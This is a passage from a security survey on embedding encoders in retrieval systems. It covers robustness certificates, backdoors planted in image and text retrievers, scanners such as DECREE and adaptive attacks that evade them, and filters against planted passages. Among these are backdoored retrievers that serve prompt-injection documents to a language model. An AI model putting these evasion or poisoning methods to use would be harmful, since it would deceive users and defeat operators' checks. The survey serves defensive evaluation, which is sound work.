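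The same limit on d means that the radius cannot exceed 1.35σ. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 1/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.52. The largest σ that Wu and colleagues tested was 1, so even a perfect margin would not have covered that change. Most of the attacks described earlier had larger budgets, from 4/255 to 16/255. The certificate is more useful against changes to a few pixels. For example, a radius of 0.25 covers changing a single pixel value by up to a quarter of its range.

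The average g cannot be computed exactly, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from n noisy copies and subtract an allowance for sampling error from the measured margin:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{8F^2\ln\big(4(m+1)/\alpha\big)}{3n}}$$

Here m is the number of values in an embedding and α is the accepted probability that the certificate is wrong. They used m = 128 and α = 0.01. For a measured margin of 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives:

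| Noisy copies | Allowance | Remaining margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Wu and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took about three minutes per image on a Tesla P40, an older processor. With σ at 1, about 4% of correctly retrieved images could not be certified because of the allowance, compared with 14% at 10,000 copies. Their method also smooths the stored images, so preparing a collection of a million would take nearly six years on one such processor. But the margin argument only requires the stored vectors to stay fixed, so an operator could probably leave them unsmoothed and accept different margins.

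The main experiments used Online-Products, a set of 120,053 product photographs, with 11,318 classes for training and another 1,000 for testing. Wu and colleagues also tested on photographs of birds and cars. They plotted certified recall, the share of test images that retrieve the right class and have a certified radius above r, but gave no exact figures. With little noise, many images had small certified radii but none had large ones. More noise made larger radii possible but lowered recall at small ones. Training the original encoder on noisy images helped in every setting, probably because an encoder that has only seen clean photographs embeds noisy ones poorly.

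### Certificates for large encoders

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certified the robustness of image-to-caption search with CLIP and a similar encoder, SigLIP 2. They kept the encoders' weights frozen and added two networks: a small one that removes noise from each image before encoding, and another that adjusts the embedding afterwards.

Their certificate compares two cosines. One, c, is the average cosine between the embedding of the clean image and those of its noisy copies. The other, γ, is the cosine with the clean embedding below which a competing caption could take first place. The radius is

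$$r=\sigma\Big[\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1+c}{2}\Big)-\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\Big)\Big]$$

In the two-item example, the order flips after a turn of about 8 degrees, so γ is 0.990. With σ at 0.25, an average cosine of 0.998 gives a radius of 0.13, and an average below 0.990 gives no certificate.

The next table shows the share of MS COCO photographs for which the search returned a correct caption first and that result was certified at the given radius. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, with σ = 0.25.

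| Encoder | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0 | Radius 0.125 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.1% | 45.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 67.7% | 60.1% | 27.3% | 20.6% | 16.0% |

They did much better on ImageNet classification with 50 classes and σ at 0.5. With CLIP, 72.6% of images had a certificate at a radius of 0.5. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the COCO captions, many of which describe similar scenes, so the best wrong caption is often very close to the right one, while classes are further apart. Large document collections probably have the same problem.

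The last column of the table, which shows certificates for 9% to 16% of COCO images, is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. With the same σ, Xia and colleagues could not guarantee for any of 2,500 ImageNet photographs that a change of size 0.5 would leave the embedding with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the original. Keeping the right caption ranked first is a stricter requirement whenever γ is above 0.5, and they report that γ is high for most COCO images. The two results use different photographs, but that seems unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

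Certificates can also greatly understate an encoder's robustness. With CLIP and σ at 0.5, Xia and colleagues could guarantee a cosine of at least 0.5 at a radius of 0.75 for only 0.8% of images. Yet 98% of images stayed above that cosine under a strong gradient attack with a limit of 2. The true figure for each limit lies between the share of images they could certify and the share that survived the attack. When they added smoothing to the vision-language model LLaVA, they averaged only eight noisy copies to save time, so those results measure its resistance to particular attacks but don't prove it is robust.

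### Limits set by a fixed extractor

A certificate shows that a particular search is safe within some radius. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) instead proves a lower bound on the error of any classifier built on a given frozen extractor.

Suppose an attacker can change two inputs from different classes, each within the budget, so that the extractor gives both the same vector. A classifier that sees only this vector can't be right about both. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of classifying the two inputs correctly under attack, then q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1. Bhagoji and colleagues collect all such pairs they can find and compute the lowest average loss that these constraints allow.

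An extractor creates extra conflicts when it discards information. In one of their examples, the extractor replaces negative coordinates with zero, as the common ReLU step in neural networks does. The inputs (1, 4) and (9, −5) are 12.04 apart, so making them identical without the extractor means moving each by 6.02. With the extractor, moving each by 5 is enough. The first moves to (4, 0) and the second to (4, −5), and the extractor outputs (4, 0) for both.

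Bhagoji and colleagues tested small networks on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. In fully connected networks, the first linear layer and the ReLU step after it each raised the lowest achievable loss, and narrower networks did worse. Extractors from adversarially trained networks did better than those from normally trained ones. A PGD-style search found far fewer conflicts than their algorithm, which solves a series of convex optimisation problems. Their algorithm can also miss conflicts, but this only makes the proven lower limit on loss too low.

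In a retrieval system, the limit applies to the search, the stored items and the reader together, provided that their only information about the input is the extractor's vector. Changing the stored images or the voting rule cannot remove it. But the proof treats a finite set of examples as the whole data distribution and counts only exact matches between vectors. The method for finding conflicts also cannot handle attention, so it does not work on CLIP, DINOv2 or the usual text encoders.

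*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* proves that the robustness of a representation can limit the robustness of a linear classifier trained on it, regardless of the pretraining method. Training an extractor without labels therefore does not avoid this kind of limit.

### Declining to answer

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, drop the Lipschitz bound. In their model, a tiny change to the input can move the embedding any distance, but only along a random line or within a random low-dimensional subspace that the attacker cannot choose. The attacker knows everything else, including the classifier.

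They prove that any classifier that must always answer is vulnerable in this model, however well separated the classes are. For at least one class, the attacker succeeds with significant probability. Roughly, this is because inputs from two classes look almost the same after moving far enough in the same direction, so any label the classifier gives them is wrong for one of the classes.

A nearest-neighbour classifier can avoid this by answering only when the nearest stored example is within a distance τ. The attacker's line then has to pass within τ of an example from another class. If there is only one such example, 2τ from the input, a random line through the input passes close enough with a probability of one in three in two dimensions, 13% in three and about 0.06% in ten. More stored examples give the attacker more targets, so the guarantee requires the distance between classes to be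 large compared with τ. If ordinary inputs are also assumed to form dense clusters, the classifier does not decline too often.

Balcan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 512-dimensional embeddings and an attacker limited to a random line. Under attack, a linear classifier misclassified every image. With τ at 3, the nearest-neighbour classifier misclassified 40.7% of images when the encoder was trained without labels and 60.5% when it was trained with them. When they also removed outliers from the stored examples, these rates fell to 1.2% and 2.8%, but the classifier declined to answer for 33.4% of ordinary images with the label-free encoder and 10.6% with the encoder trained on labels.

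The weak point of this argument is the random line, because an attacker with the encoder's weights isn't limited to one. The adversarial illusions described earlier reached a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the chosen label, so a distance threshold would have to be very strict to reject them. It also wouldn't stop planted items, which are dangerous because they are close to the query.

### Edited text and added items

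Certification methods for text mask random words instead of adding Gaussian noise, which makes little sense for words. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for second-stage models that re-order search results. It compares two documents many times, masking different words each time, and takes a vote. The certificate guarantees that an attacker cannot move a document from below the top K into the top K by replacing at most a given number of its words.

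If an attacker replaces five words in a 100-word document and each masked copy shows only ten words, about 58% of the copies contain none of the replaced words, so their votes stay the same. Even if the other 42% all switch, the original result keeps its majority if it started with more than 92% of the votes.

Liu and colleagues report certifying over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of each candidate's text. An earlier method, CertDR, covered only synonym swaps from a list that the defender had to know in advance. The simple count cannot explain the 30% figure, because fewer than half the copies are untouched when that many words are replaced, even if each copy shows only two words. The result probably depends on a finer estimate of how often partly altered copies change their vote, and the guarantee's reliability depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The formal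 definition covers replaced words but not inserted ones, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to an attacker who pastes in the query.

*CluCERT* (2025) smooths over masked and replaced words for text classification. An operator could average a text encoder's embeddings over masked copies, but this would give no certificate for typical search queries. MS MARCO queries have six words on average. If each copy shows three of them and embeddings have length 1, replacing one word changes half the copies and could move the average embedding by up to 1. The margin argument requires it to move less than d/2, which is at most 1.

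Added items are a more basic problem, because certificates for a changed query hold only if the stored collection stays fixed. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* states this condition. If an attacker adds an item with the same embedding as the query, its distance from the query is zero and nothing can rank above it, whatever the value of L.

Researchers still measure robustness to corpus poisoning by running attacks. Li and colleagues did so for encoders built from large language models, and *ProGRank* (2026), a defence for text retrievers, was tested against three known attacks. No certificate against added items seems to have been published for the encoder itself. A simple count does guarantee that if an attacker can add only three items, at least seven of the original top ten will remain in the top ten. A proof about the reader's answer can start from that number, but it must also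 show that the other three items have limited influence on the answer.

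## How can an organisation check an encoder it did not train?

An organisation can confirm where an encoder's weights came from, scan the encoder for backdoors and have outsiders attack it, but no available check can rule out a backdoor. Accuracy tests hardly help, because a backdoored encoder processes ordinary inputs normally. The best-known scan for image encoders, DECREE, detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders in its developers' tests in 2023, but none of ten in a test published in November 2026.

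### How a backdoor gets into an image encoder

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attack in which the attacker trains a clean encoder further. The attacker aims to give every picture that carries a trigger, such as a white square in the corner, nearly the same embedding as a reference picture the attacker chooses, while keeping the embeddings of all other pictures unchanged. The attacker needs some unlabelled pictures but no access to the system that will use the encoder.

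Jia and colleagues did this to OpenAI's CLIP and then trained a small traffic-sign classifier on its embeddings. The classifier was right on 82.14% of ordinary photographs, compared with 82.36% for one built on the clean CLIP. When they added the white square, it labelled 99.33% of the photographs as the attacker's chosen sign, compared with 5.37% for the classifier built on the clean encoder. They tested classifiers, but a search would probably be vulnerable too, since it would return whatever the corpus holds near the reference picture.

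The maker of an encoder may not know that it contains a backdoor, because a company that gathers hundreds of millions of images from the web can't inspect them all by hand. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), an attacker can paste a small patch onto public pictures of one category and wait for someone to collect them as training data. Many label-free methods train an encoder to match two altered views of the same picture. The patch looks much the same in both views, so learning to recognise it is probably an easy way to reduce the loss.

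### Backdoors in text retrievers

A text backdoor can use a topic as its trigger. Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, assume that the victim fine-tunes a retriever on the attacker's dataset. Some training pairs in this dataset match questions about one topic, such as nutrition, with a single planted document that contains instructions for the language model. After fine-tuning, this document ranked first for 97% to 100% of questions on the topic, even in a collection of more than five million documents.

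After fine-tuning on the poisoned data, the share of ordinary questions with a relevant document ranked first in a medical collection rose from 48% to 51% or 52%. Clean data raised it to 52%. A developer who checked only search quality would conclude that the training had worked.

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, built a backdoor triggered by grammar mistakes, so that users would set it off by accident. They added mistakes to both the question and the right passage in 20% of the training pairs for the retriever DPR, and planted 10,000 passages with similar mistakes among 21 million. On five question sets, at least one planted passage reached the top five results for 9% to 52% of ungrammatical questions, but for at most 1.5% of grammatical ones. The main results don't include a DPR trained on clean data and tested on the same ungrammatical questions, so some of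 these retrievals might have happened without the backdoor.

The choice of wrong answers in training also affected the top-five rate. On one question set, the rate was 3.5% when the wrong answers came only from other questions in the batch, and 59.9% when they were all hard decoys that shared many words with the question. Developers use such decoys to make retrievers more accurate.

Both of these attacks need a planted document. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) showed that a backdoored retriever can make answers worse even when no one has altered the corpus. The test used an AI agent that searches several times before answering. When a question contained the trigger, the retriever returned irrelevant passages, and the answers' F1 score (their word overlap with the right answer, out of 100) fell by 19 to 31 points. On questions without the trigger, the score changed by less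 than two points.

One of the triggers was the word "author", which can also appear in ordinary test questions. The average score would still hardly reveal it, because if 1% of the test questions contained the word and lost 28 points each, the average would fall by about 0.3 points. Comparing scores for questions that share a word would be a better test, but it needs many questions for each word.

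### Where the weights came from

The easiest check is to compare the downloaded file's cryptographic hash with one the maker has published or signed. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one weight changes the hash. The organisation should get the published hash directly from the maker, since someone who replaces the file on a download page can usually replace the hash next to it.

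A matching hash protects against one of the two attackers that Jia and colleagues describe, a third party who alters a public encoder and republishes it. It doesn't protect against the other, a maker who planted the backdoor, or against a maker who unknowingly trained on poisoned images. The organisation also can't use the original's hash to check the many fine-tuned versions of popular encoders on public platforms, because their weights are supposed to differ from the original's. For these, it needs to know who fine-tuned them and on what data. It could also fine-tune the original itself, but Clop and Teglia's experiment shows that this only helps if the training data are trustworthy.

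If a supplier runs the encoder on its own servers, the customer has no file to check. The customer can at least use Garra and colleagues' fingerprinting method to confirm that the supplier is running the encoder it promised.

### Scanning for a trigger

Older scanners look for backdoors in classifiers, and a retrieval system may have no classifier to scan. Even when there is one, these scanners can miss a backdoor in the encoder underneath. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) built three classifiers on one backdoored encoder. The scanner Neural Cleanse flagged only the classifier whose classes included the attacker's target.

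The DECREE scanner examines the encoder directly and needs no labels. It relies on a side effect of the backdoor, which is that every picture with the trigger lands near the same target embedding. In one clean encoder, adding a trigger to random pictures raised their average cosine similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. In the backdoored version, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99.

DECREE doesn't know the trigger, so it searches for the smallest one that has this effect. It uses a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 (none) to 1 (all):

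$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,t$$

The method starts from a random pattern and mask, encodes a batch of altered pictures, computes the gradient and adjusts both to make the sum of the mask m as small as possible while keeping the average cosine similarity between the encoded pictures above 0.99. (The paper prints the mask inverted, which would reward large triggers.) The score is roughly the share of the picture that the trigger covers. For example, a white square of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a picture of 224 by 224. A score below 0.1 counts as a sign of a backdoor, because a clean encoder usually needs a much larger pattern before it encodes all the pictures alike.

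Feng and colleagues scanned 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. The scan missed three backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. It took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders and still worked with pictures from outside the encoder's training data. When the backdoor's target was a picture, they included only backdoors that worked at least 99% of the time, so the results give little evidence of how well the scan detects weaker ones.

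An alarm would still need further checking. If one downloaded encoder in a thousand had a backdoor and the false alarm rate were 2 in 111, scanning a thousand encoders would produce about 18 false alarms for each real one.

### What later attacks did to the scan

The scan still works on older attacks. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that the triggers it recovered from CLIP models with standard backdoors were about a tenth the size of the one from a clean CLIP. It does much worse against attackers who prepare for it:

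| Backdoor | Result of the DECREE scan |
|---|---|
| Three older types, 333 encoders | 330 flagged |
| Adaptive attack by Feng and colleagues, one encoder | Score 0.14, missed |
| BadVision (2025), two encoders | Scores 0.220 and 0.498, missed |
| Poison-then-Hide (2026), ten encoders | None flagged |

In their adaptive attack, Feng and colleagues trained the encoder to spread out the embeddings of pictures containing the trigger, which reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 69.9%. They concluded that an attacker would find it hard to evade the scan and keep a high success rate, but even that lower rate is still quite useful to an attacker.

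BadVision, the attack in Liu and Zhang's *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), avoided most of that loss. It makes the encoder respond to its exact trigger, a faint pattern over the whole picture, but not to the substitutes that a scanner would find. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

Newer scanners do somewhat better. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) also searches for a trigger, and it distinguished poisoned CLIP image encoders from clean ones for three kinds of trigger pattern. It can also use the recovered trigger to repair a model. In its tests on a range of attacks, repair reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1%, while further training on clean data alone left it at 64.6%. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) raised one detector's accuracy from 4% to 60% on DRUPE,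 an attack that spreads out the embeddings to look natural. That detector scans finished classifiers, so it would be of little use for a search system.

DECREE cannot search for text triggers. Other detectors work on text, but Xu and colleagues weakened them. One well-known method separates questions with the trigger from ordinary ones. Their concealment lowered its score from 46.5 to 29.3, where 0 is guessing and 50 is perfect separation. That is still far better than guessing, but the method needs some questions with the trigger in its sample, and someone checking a new encoder wouldn't know which words to include.

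### Attacks run by someone other than the maker

A backdoor scan does not measure an encoder's vulnerability to crafted passages and images, which can fool encoders that have no backdoor. To test for this, the organisation needs someone to attack the encoder using its weights, ideally someone who does not benefit from a good result. The tester should use the organisation's own documents and typical questions, since success rates vary so much between topics, and should report the attack's strength and the other details listed in the section on measurement. This is affordable for a text encoder, since even GASLITE runs on a consumer graphics card.

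White-box attacks are a poor way to look for backdoors. Gradient attacks fool nearly every ordinary image encoder, clean or not, so a successful attack isn't evidence of tampering. A test that allows only tiny changes to each pixel also wouldn't cover a backdoor triggered by a visible patch.

If a supplier keeps an encoder's weights private, outsiders can't run the scan or a white-box attack on it. A customer could ask for a contract that gives an auditor both sides accept access to the weights. Outsiders can still test the encoder through the supplier's interface, but this tends to make it look more robust than it is.

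### After each update

If a check finds no problem, that result applies only to the weights tested. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. In one test with satellite pictures, the trigger worked on 0.01% of pictures before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. The fine-tuned model classified 93% of ordinary pictures correctly.

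The figure of 0.01% is weak evidence about whether the trigger was already moving the embeddings, because before fine-tuning the model classified only 2% of the pictures correctly, about as many as guessing would among 45 classes. Still, DECREE flagged none of the five encoders, either before or after fine-tuning.

The attacker has to guess the victim's task fairly well. A backdoor aimed at photographed house numbers almost never worked after the victim fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits. When the guess was good, the attack also worked on DINOv2, the encoder trained without labels, though less reliably. On two datasets that differed from the attacker's own, the trigger caused about 40% of the eligible pictures to be classified as the target class.

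Such a backdoor would probably never activate in a search system that keeps its encoder frozen. Private fine-tuning may protect a text encoder against passages crafted for the public version, but it could also activate the backdoor. Jin and colleagues tested only image models, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a text retriever.

Cleaning the encoder once was not enough either. Removing neurons that seemed inactive on clean pictures cut the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning from 87% to 20%, but it also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. More training restored the accuracy, but the backdoor's success rate rose again to 48%. *CLIP-Inspector* flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the success rate to about 2%, with accuracy at 95%, but it works only on CLIP.

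An organisation should repeat its checks after every round of fine-tuning and every new release, using a scanner suited to the type of encoder. With a hosted encoder, it can store the embeddings of a few hundred fixed texts and request them again each week. A clear change in the vectors would mean the supplier had changed the model.

### Backdoors that no scan could find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scanning has limits in principle. One of their constructions adds a hidden check for a digital signature to any classifier. An attacker with the secret key can slightly change an input so that it carries a valid signature, and the classifier then gives the answer the attacker chose. On all other inputs it behaves like the original classifier. Without the key, finding an input on which the two differ would amount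 to forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. So no realistic number of test queries will reveal the backdoor, although someone who reads the weights might notice the added check.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from people who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the next layer. The attacker draws the first layer's numbers from a specially prepared distribution. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem related to those behind modern lattice cryptography, and solving it is also believed to be infeasible.

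Neither construction directly covers a trained encoder such as CLIP or Contriever. The signature check would presumably work on an encoder, since it can be attached to almost any function, but the construction that stays hidden even when the weights are inspected depends on the random layer. The proofs do mean that a clean scan can't serve as a general guarantee. They don't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor, or that scanning is useless against the cruder backdoors that attackers are more likely to use.

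An organisation can sometimes disable a backdoor it can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding noise to each input at the time of use, which could destroy a finely tuned trigger. This is similar to the randomised smoothing used for mathematical certificates. Retraining the encoder from scratch with trusted data and trusted random numbers would avoid the problem, but few organisations could afford to do this for a large encoder.

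### What official guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 list for language-model applications. The entry, which is mostly about stored data, recommends access controls on the vector database, validation of data sources and logs of what the system retrieves. These would help against planted documents but not against a backdoored encoder. The list's entry on supply chains is more relevant here. It recommends signatures and file hashes for models from outside, and adversarial testing before adoption.

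The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy gives organisations a common vocabulary for backdoors, poisoned training data and compromised suppliers, but it does not set a test that an embedding model has to pass.

Research on defences has a similar gap. Tran and colleagues sort defences for retrieval-augmented systems into four stages: retrieval, re-ranking, generation and tracing errors back to their source. They include no separate stage for inspecting an encoder before use.

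No independent scheme seems to certify individual encoders against backdoors or crafted inputs. Outside auditors can certify a company's management of AI under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, not the weights of any particular model.

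## Do filters and a second encoder catch what the first one misses?

Filters and a second retrieval method catch most crafted passages that weren't designed to evade them, but far fewer of those that were. In a 2026 test, adding keyword search to an encoder cut an attack's success rate from 38% to 0%, but an attack aimed at both methods succeeded in all 25 trials. Some defences come with a proven limit on how much planted passages can harm the answer. The proofs hold only if the system retrieves very few of these passages, and an attacker who copies the user's question can often get more of them retrieved.

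### Filters for odd text and long vectors

A perplexity filter removes passages that a language model finds too improbable. For a passage of n tokens, where the model gives each token wᵢ a probability pᵢ based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

A perplexity filter screens passages by how uncertain a language model is about their tokens. A perplexity of 100 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose each token from 100 equally likely ones. A norm filter screens passages by the length of their embeddings.

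Ben-Tov and Sharif set the thresholds for the perplexity and norm filters at the highest values among ordinary passages, so that the filters would not remove anything legitimate. Both filters stopped plain GASLITE passages. On E5, versions designed to evade the perplexity filter kept most of their success. The norm filter was much more effective on Contriever-ms, where the attack lost most of its success once it had to avoid long vectors.

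Norm filters give little protection to encoders that use cosine similarity or, like DPR, produce vectors of similar length. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a norm filter on DPR removed at most 13% of the planted passages and usually almost none.

Perplexity filters can be used with any encoder, but they work best against clumsy text. Kim and colleagues' filter removed at least 99.6% of the passages planted by two attacks based on HotFlip. It removed only 55% on Natural Questions, 62% on HotpotQA and 21% on MS MARCO when a third attack used a language model to choose more natural wording.

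Some planted passages have lower perplexity than real ones. *RAGPart & RAGMask* reports an average perplexity of 143 for ordinary documents from Natural Questions and 989 for those altered with HotFlip to fool Contriever. Documents with a copied query averaged 119, and fluent paraphrases written by a language model averaged 74. No perplexity threshold could remove most of the copied-query documents or paraphrases without also removing most of the ordinary documents.

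*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that detection filters barely changed the attack success rate in most scenarios. The paper attributes this to the variety of sources in a typical collection, which makes it hard to define what normal text looks like.

### What independence buys

Suppose a system returns only passages that two encoders both rank in their top ten. If crafted passages fool the first encoder for 80% of queries, and 5% of these successes carry over to the second, the attack gets past both for 4% of queries:

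$$P(\text{both})=P(\text{first})\times P(\text{second}\mid\text{first})=0.80\times0.05=0.04$$

The benefit depends on the carry-over rate, which can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 30% of the successes exploit a weakness that both encoders inherited, and these always carry over. The other 70% still carry over 5% of the time, so the overall rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 33.5%. The table compares this with some other hypothetical cases:

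| Situation | Carry-over rate | Gets past both |
|---|---|---|
| Attack built on the first encoder only | 5% | 4% |
| 30% of successes exploit a shared weakness | 33.5% | 26.8% |
| Attack optimised against both encoders | 75% | 60% |
| Two copies of the same encoder | 100% | 80% |

Encoders from different companies may be less independent than they look. Many start from the same base model or train on the same MS MARCO pairs, so they probably learn similar criteria for relevance. But encoders with shared origins do not always fail on the same inputs. As described earlier, images altered to attack CLIP also worked against the related ImageBind, but HotFlip passages made to attack Contriever rarely worked against Contriever-ms.

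For HotFlip passages, 5% is a cautious figure, because fewer than 1% carried over in most of the earlier transfer tests. Fluent text carries over far more often. *RAGPart & RAGMask* describes a language model trained to paraphrase irrelevant documents until Contriever returns them for a given query. On Natural Questions, the paraphrases succeeded 91% of the time on Contriever, 81% on a multilingual version of E5, 79% on ANCE and 70% on GTE-large. The tests appear to have used the same passages and queries throughout. If so, at least 91 + 70 − 100 = 61% of the attempts succeeded on both Contriever and GTE-large, and requiring the two encoders to agree would have stopped well under half of the attempts.

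Requiring both encoders to agree also lowers ordinary search quality. If the first encoder finds the right passage for 80% of queries and the second finds it for 85% of those, the combined system finds it for 68% of all queries. A system that accepts passages from either encoder avoids this loss but gives the attacker two chances. If the attacker plants one passage for each encoder, and each succeeds independently for 80% of queries, at least one gets through for 96% of queries.

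### Combining an encoder with keyword search

Tests of two neural encoders working together under poisoning seem to be missing from the literature. The available tests of combined retrieval use BM25, the keyword method. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, paired it with an OpenAI encoder and gave each document d the score

$$\alpha\,\hat v(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d)$$

where v̂ is the encoder's similarity and b̂ is the BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query. With α at 0.5, a crafted passage that scores 1.0 with the encoder but only 0.1 with BM25 gets 0.55. A genuine passage with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.85 and ranks above it.

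Thornton's attacker knows the kind of query to target and has either the encoder or a stand-in for it. The attacker plants two documents, one mostly harmless and one with harmful instructions, and succeeds if both reach the top five. On 67,941 posts from a security forum, the attack succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts with the encoder alone and in none with the combined search at α = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Simply adding keywords to the documents did not help the attacker in any of 25 configurations.

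An attacker who optimised for the encoder and BM25 together defeated the defence on the targeted question in all 25 trials at every value of α. Thornton's summary gives this attack a success rate of 20% to 44%, but it counts a trial as a success only if the documents also stayed hidden on most harmless queries. The comparison is slightly unfair to the defence, because these trials searched a sample of only 2,000 posts, where the planted documents faced less than a thirtieth of the competition.

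The protection also depends on the collection. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the ordinary attack got both planted documents into the top five in all 25 trials, with or without BM25. This is probably because few of the articles discuss computer security, so the planted documents were also the best keyword matches. Thornton did not measure how the combined search affected ordinary search quality.

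Sung and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who knows the user's query but has no access to the retriever's weights. Their system combined BM25 with older, non-neural embeddings and merged the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. If a passage ranks r₁ in one list and r₂ in the other, its score is

$$\frac{1}{60+r_1}+\frac{1}{60+r_2}$$

A passage that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.0164. Any passage in the top 61 of both lists scores higher, so an attack that fools just one method works only if the lists share few passages.

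Copying the query into planted passages works against both BM25 and embeddings. On SciFact, one planted passage per query was enough to reach the combined top ten every time. On NFCorpus, five passages containing the query and an added instruction reached the top ten for 87.6% of queries with BM25 alone, 82.4% with the embeddings alone and 91.0% with the combination. Merging the lists thus made this attack slightly more successful than against either method alone. Sung and colleagues also tried re-ranking the results for variety, which left these rates unchanged. Re-ranking still picks the most relevant candidate first, and that is often a copied query.

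*RAGuard* predicts that attackers of combined systems will write passages for both methods, as Thornton's joint attack did.

### Splitting and masking passages

Other defences use the same encoder but make it harder for a few words to determine a document's score. RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments, encodes them separately and averages the embeddings of every combination of k fragments. With N = 5 and k = 3, each document gets ten averaged embeddings. The system runs one search for each combination and returns the documents that appear in the most result lists.

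Suppose one fragment of a planted document scores 0.9 with the query and the other four score 0.1. With dot-product scoring, a combination of three fragments that includes the crafted one scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37, and a combination without it scores 0.1. A genuine document whose fragments all score 0.5 ranks above the planted document in every list.

RAGMask retrieves more candidates than it needs, then encodes each document again several times, hiding a different short stretch each time. If hiding a stretch lowers the document's similarity to the query by more than a set amount, the system deletes that stretch. It then re-ranks the documents. For twenty documents of 200 tokens and masks of ten tokens, this takes 400 extra encodings per query. RAGPart does its extra encoding in advance but needs a larger index.

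The next table gives results on Natural Questions. The middle columns show how often the system found at least one relevant document when it was not under attack, and the last three show how often the fluent paraphrases succeeded.

| Encoder | Found: no defence | Found: RAGPart | Found: RAGMask | Attack: no defence | Attack: RAGPart | Attack: RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
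| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE-large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

Both defences stopped most attacks, but ANCE lost two thirds of its successful searches with RAGPart. The paper describes this as preserving utility, which is hard to accept for a system that people rely on to find documents. The table also reports RAGMask's search losses with one-token masks but its protection with ten-token masks, so the results don't describe a single working system. A separate experiment on financial questions used ten-token masks for both measurements. With a strict setting, successful searches fell from 74% to 66% and successful attacks from 95% to 7%. A looser setting kept successful searches at 74% but let 49% of attacks through.

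Requiring all ten lists to agree, instead of taking a vote, reduced successful searches even more. With multilingual E5 on financial questions, the share of successful searches fell from 79% to 32%, compared with 60% for the vote. Two encoders would probably lose less than ten lists do, but the result shows that strict agreement can remove many good documents.

The HotFlip attacks in the main tests were weak because they ran for only 30 steps. With 100 steps, the success rate on undefended multilingual E5 rose from 16% to 90%, but both defences still held it to 2% or less. A harder test would use documents written to keep a high score after splitting or masking. The paper argues this would be difficult for optimised text, but concedes that neither defence can stop a false document that is naturally about the question. For example, "The capital of France is Berlin" answers a question about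 France's capital as directly as the true sentence does, and every part of it is relevant.

### Checking the words that matter most

Kim and colleagues' own defence, GMTP, looks for unnatural words among those that most affect a passage's similarity to the query. It uses the encoder's gradient to find up to ten of the most influential tokens. It then hides each one in turn and uses BERT, a small language model, to estimate how likely the original token is in that position. The system discards the passage if the average for the five least likely tokens is below a tenth of the average for known relevant documents.

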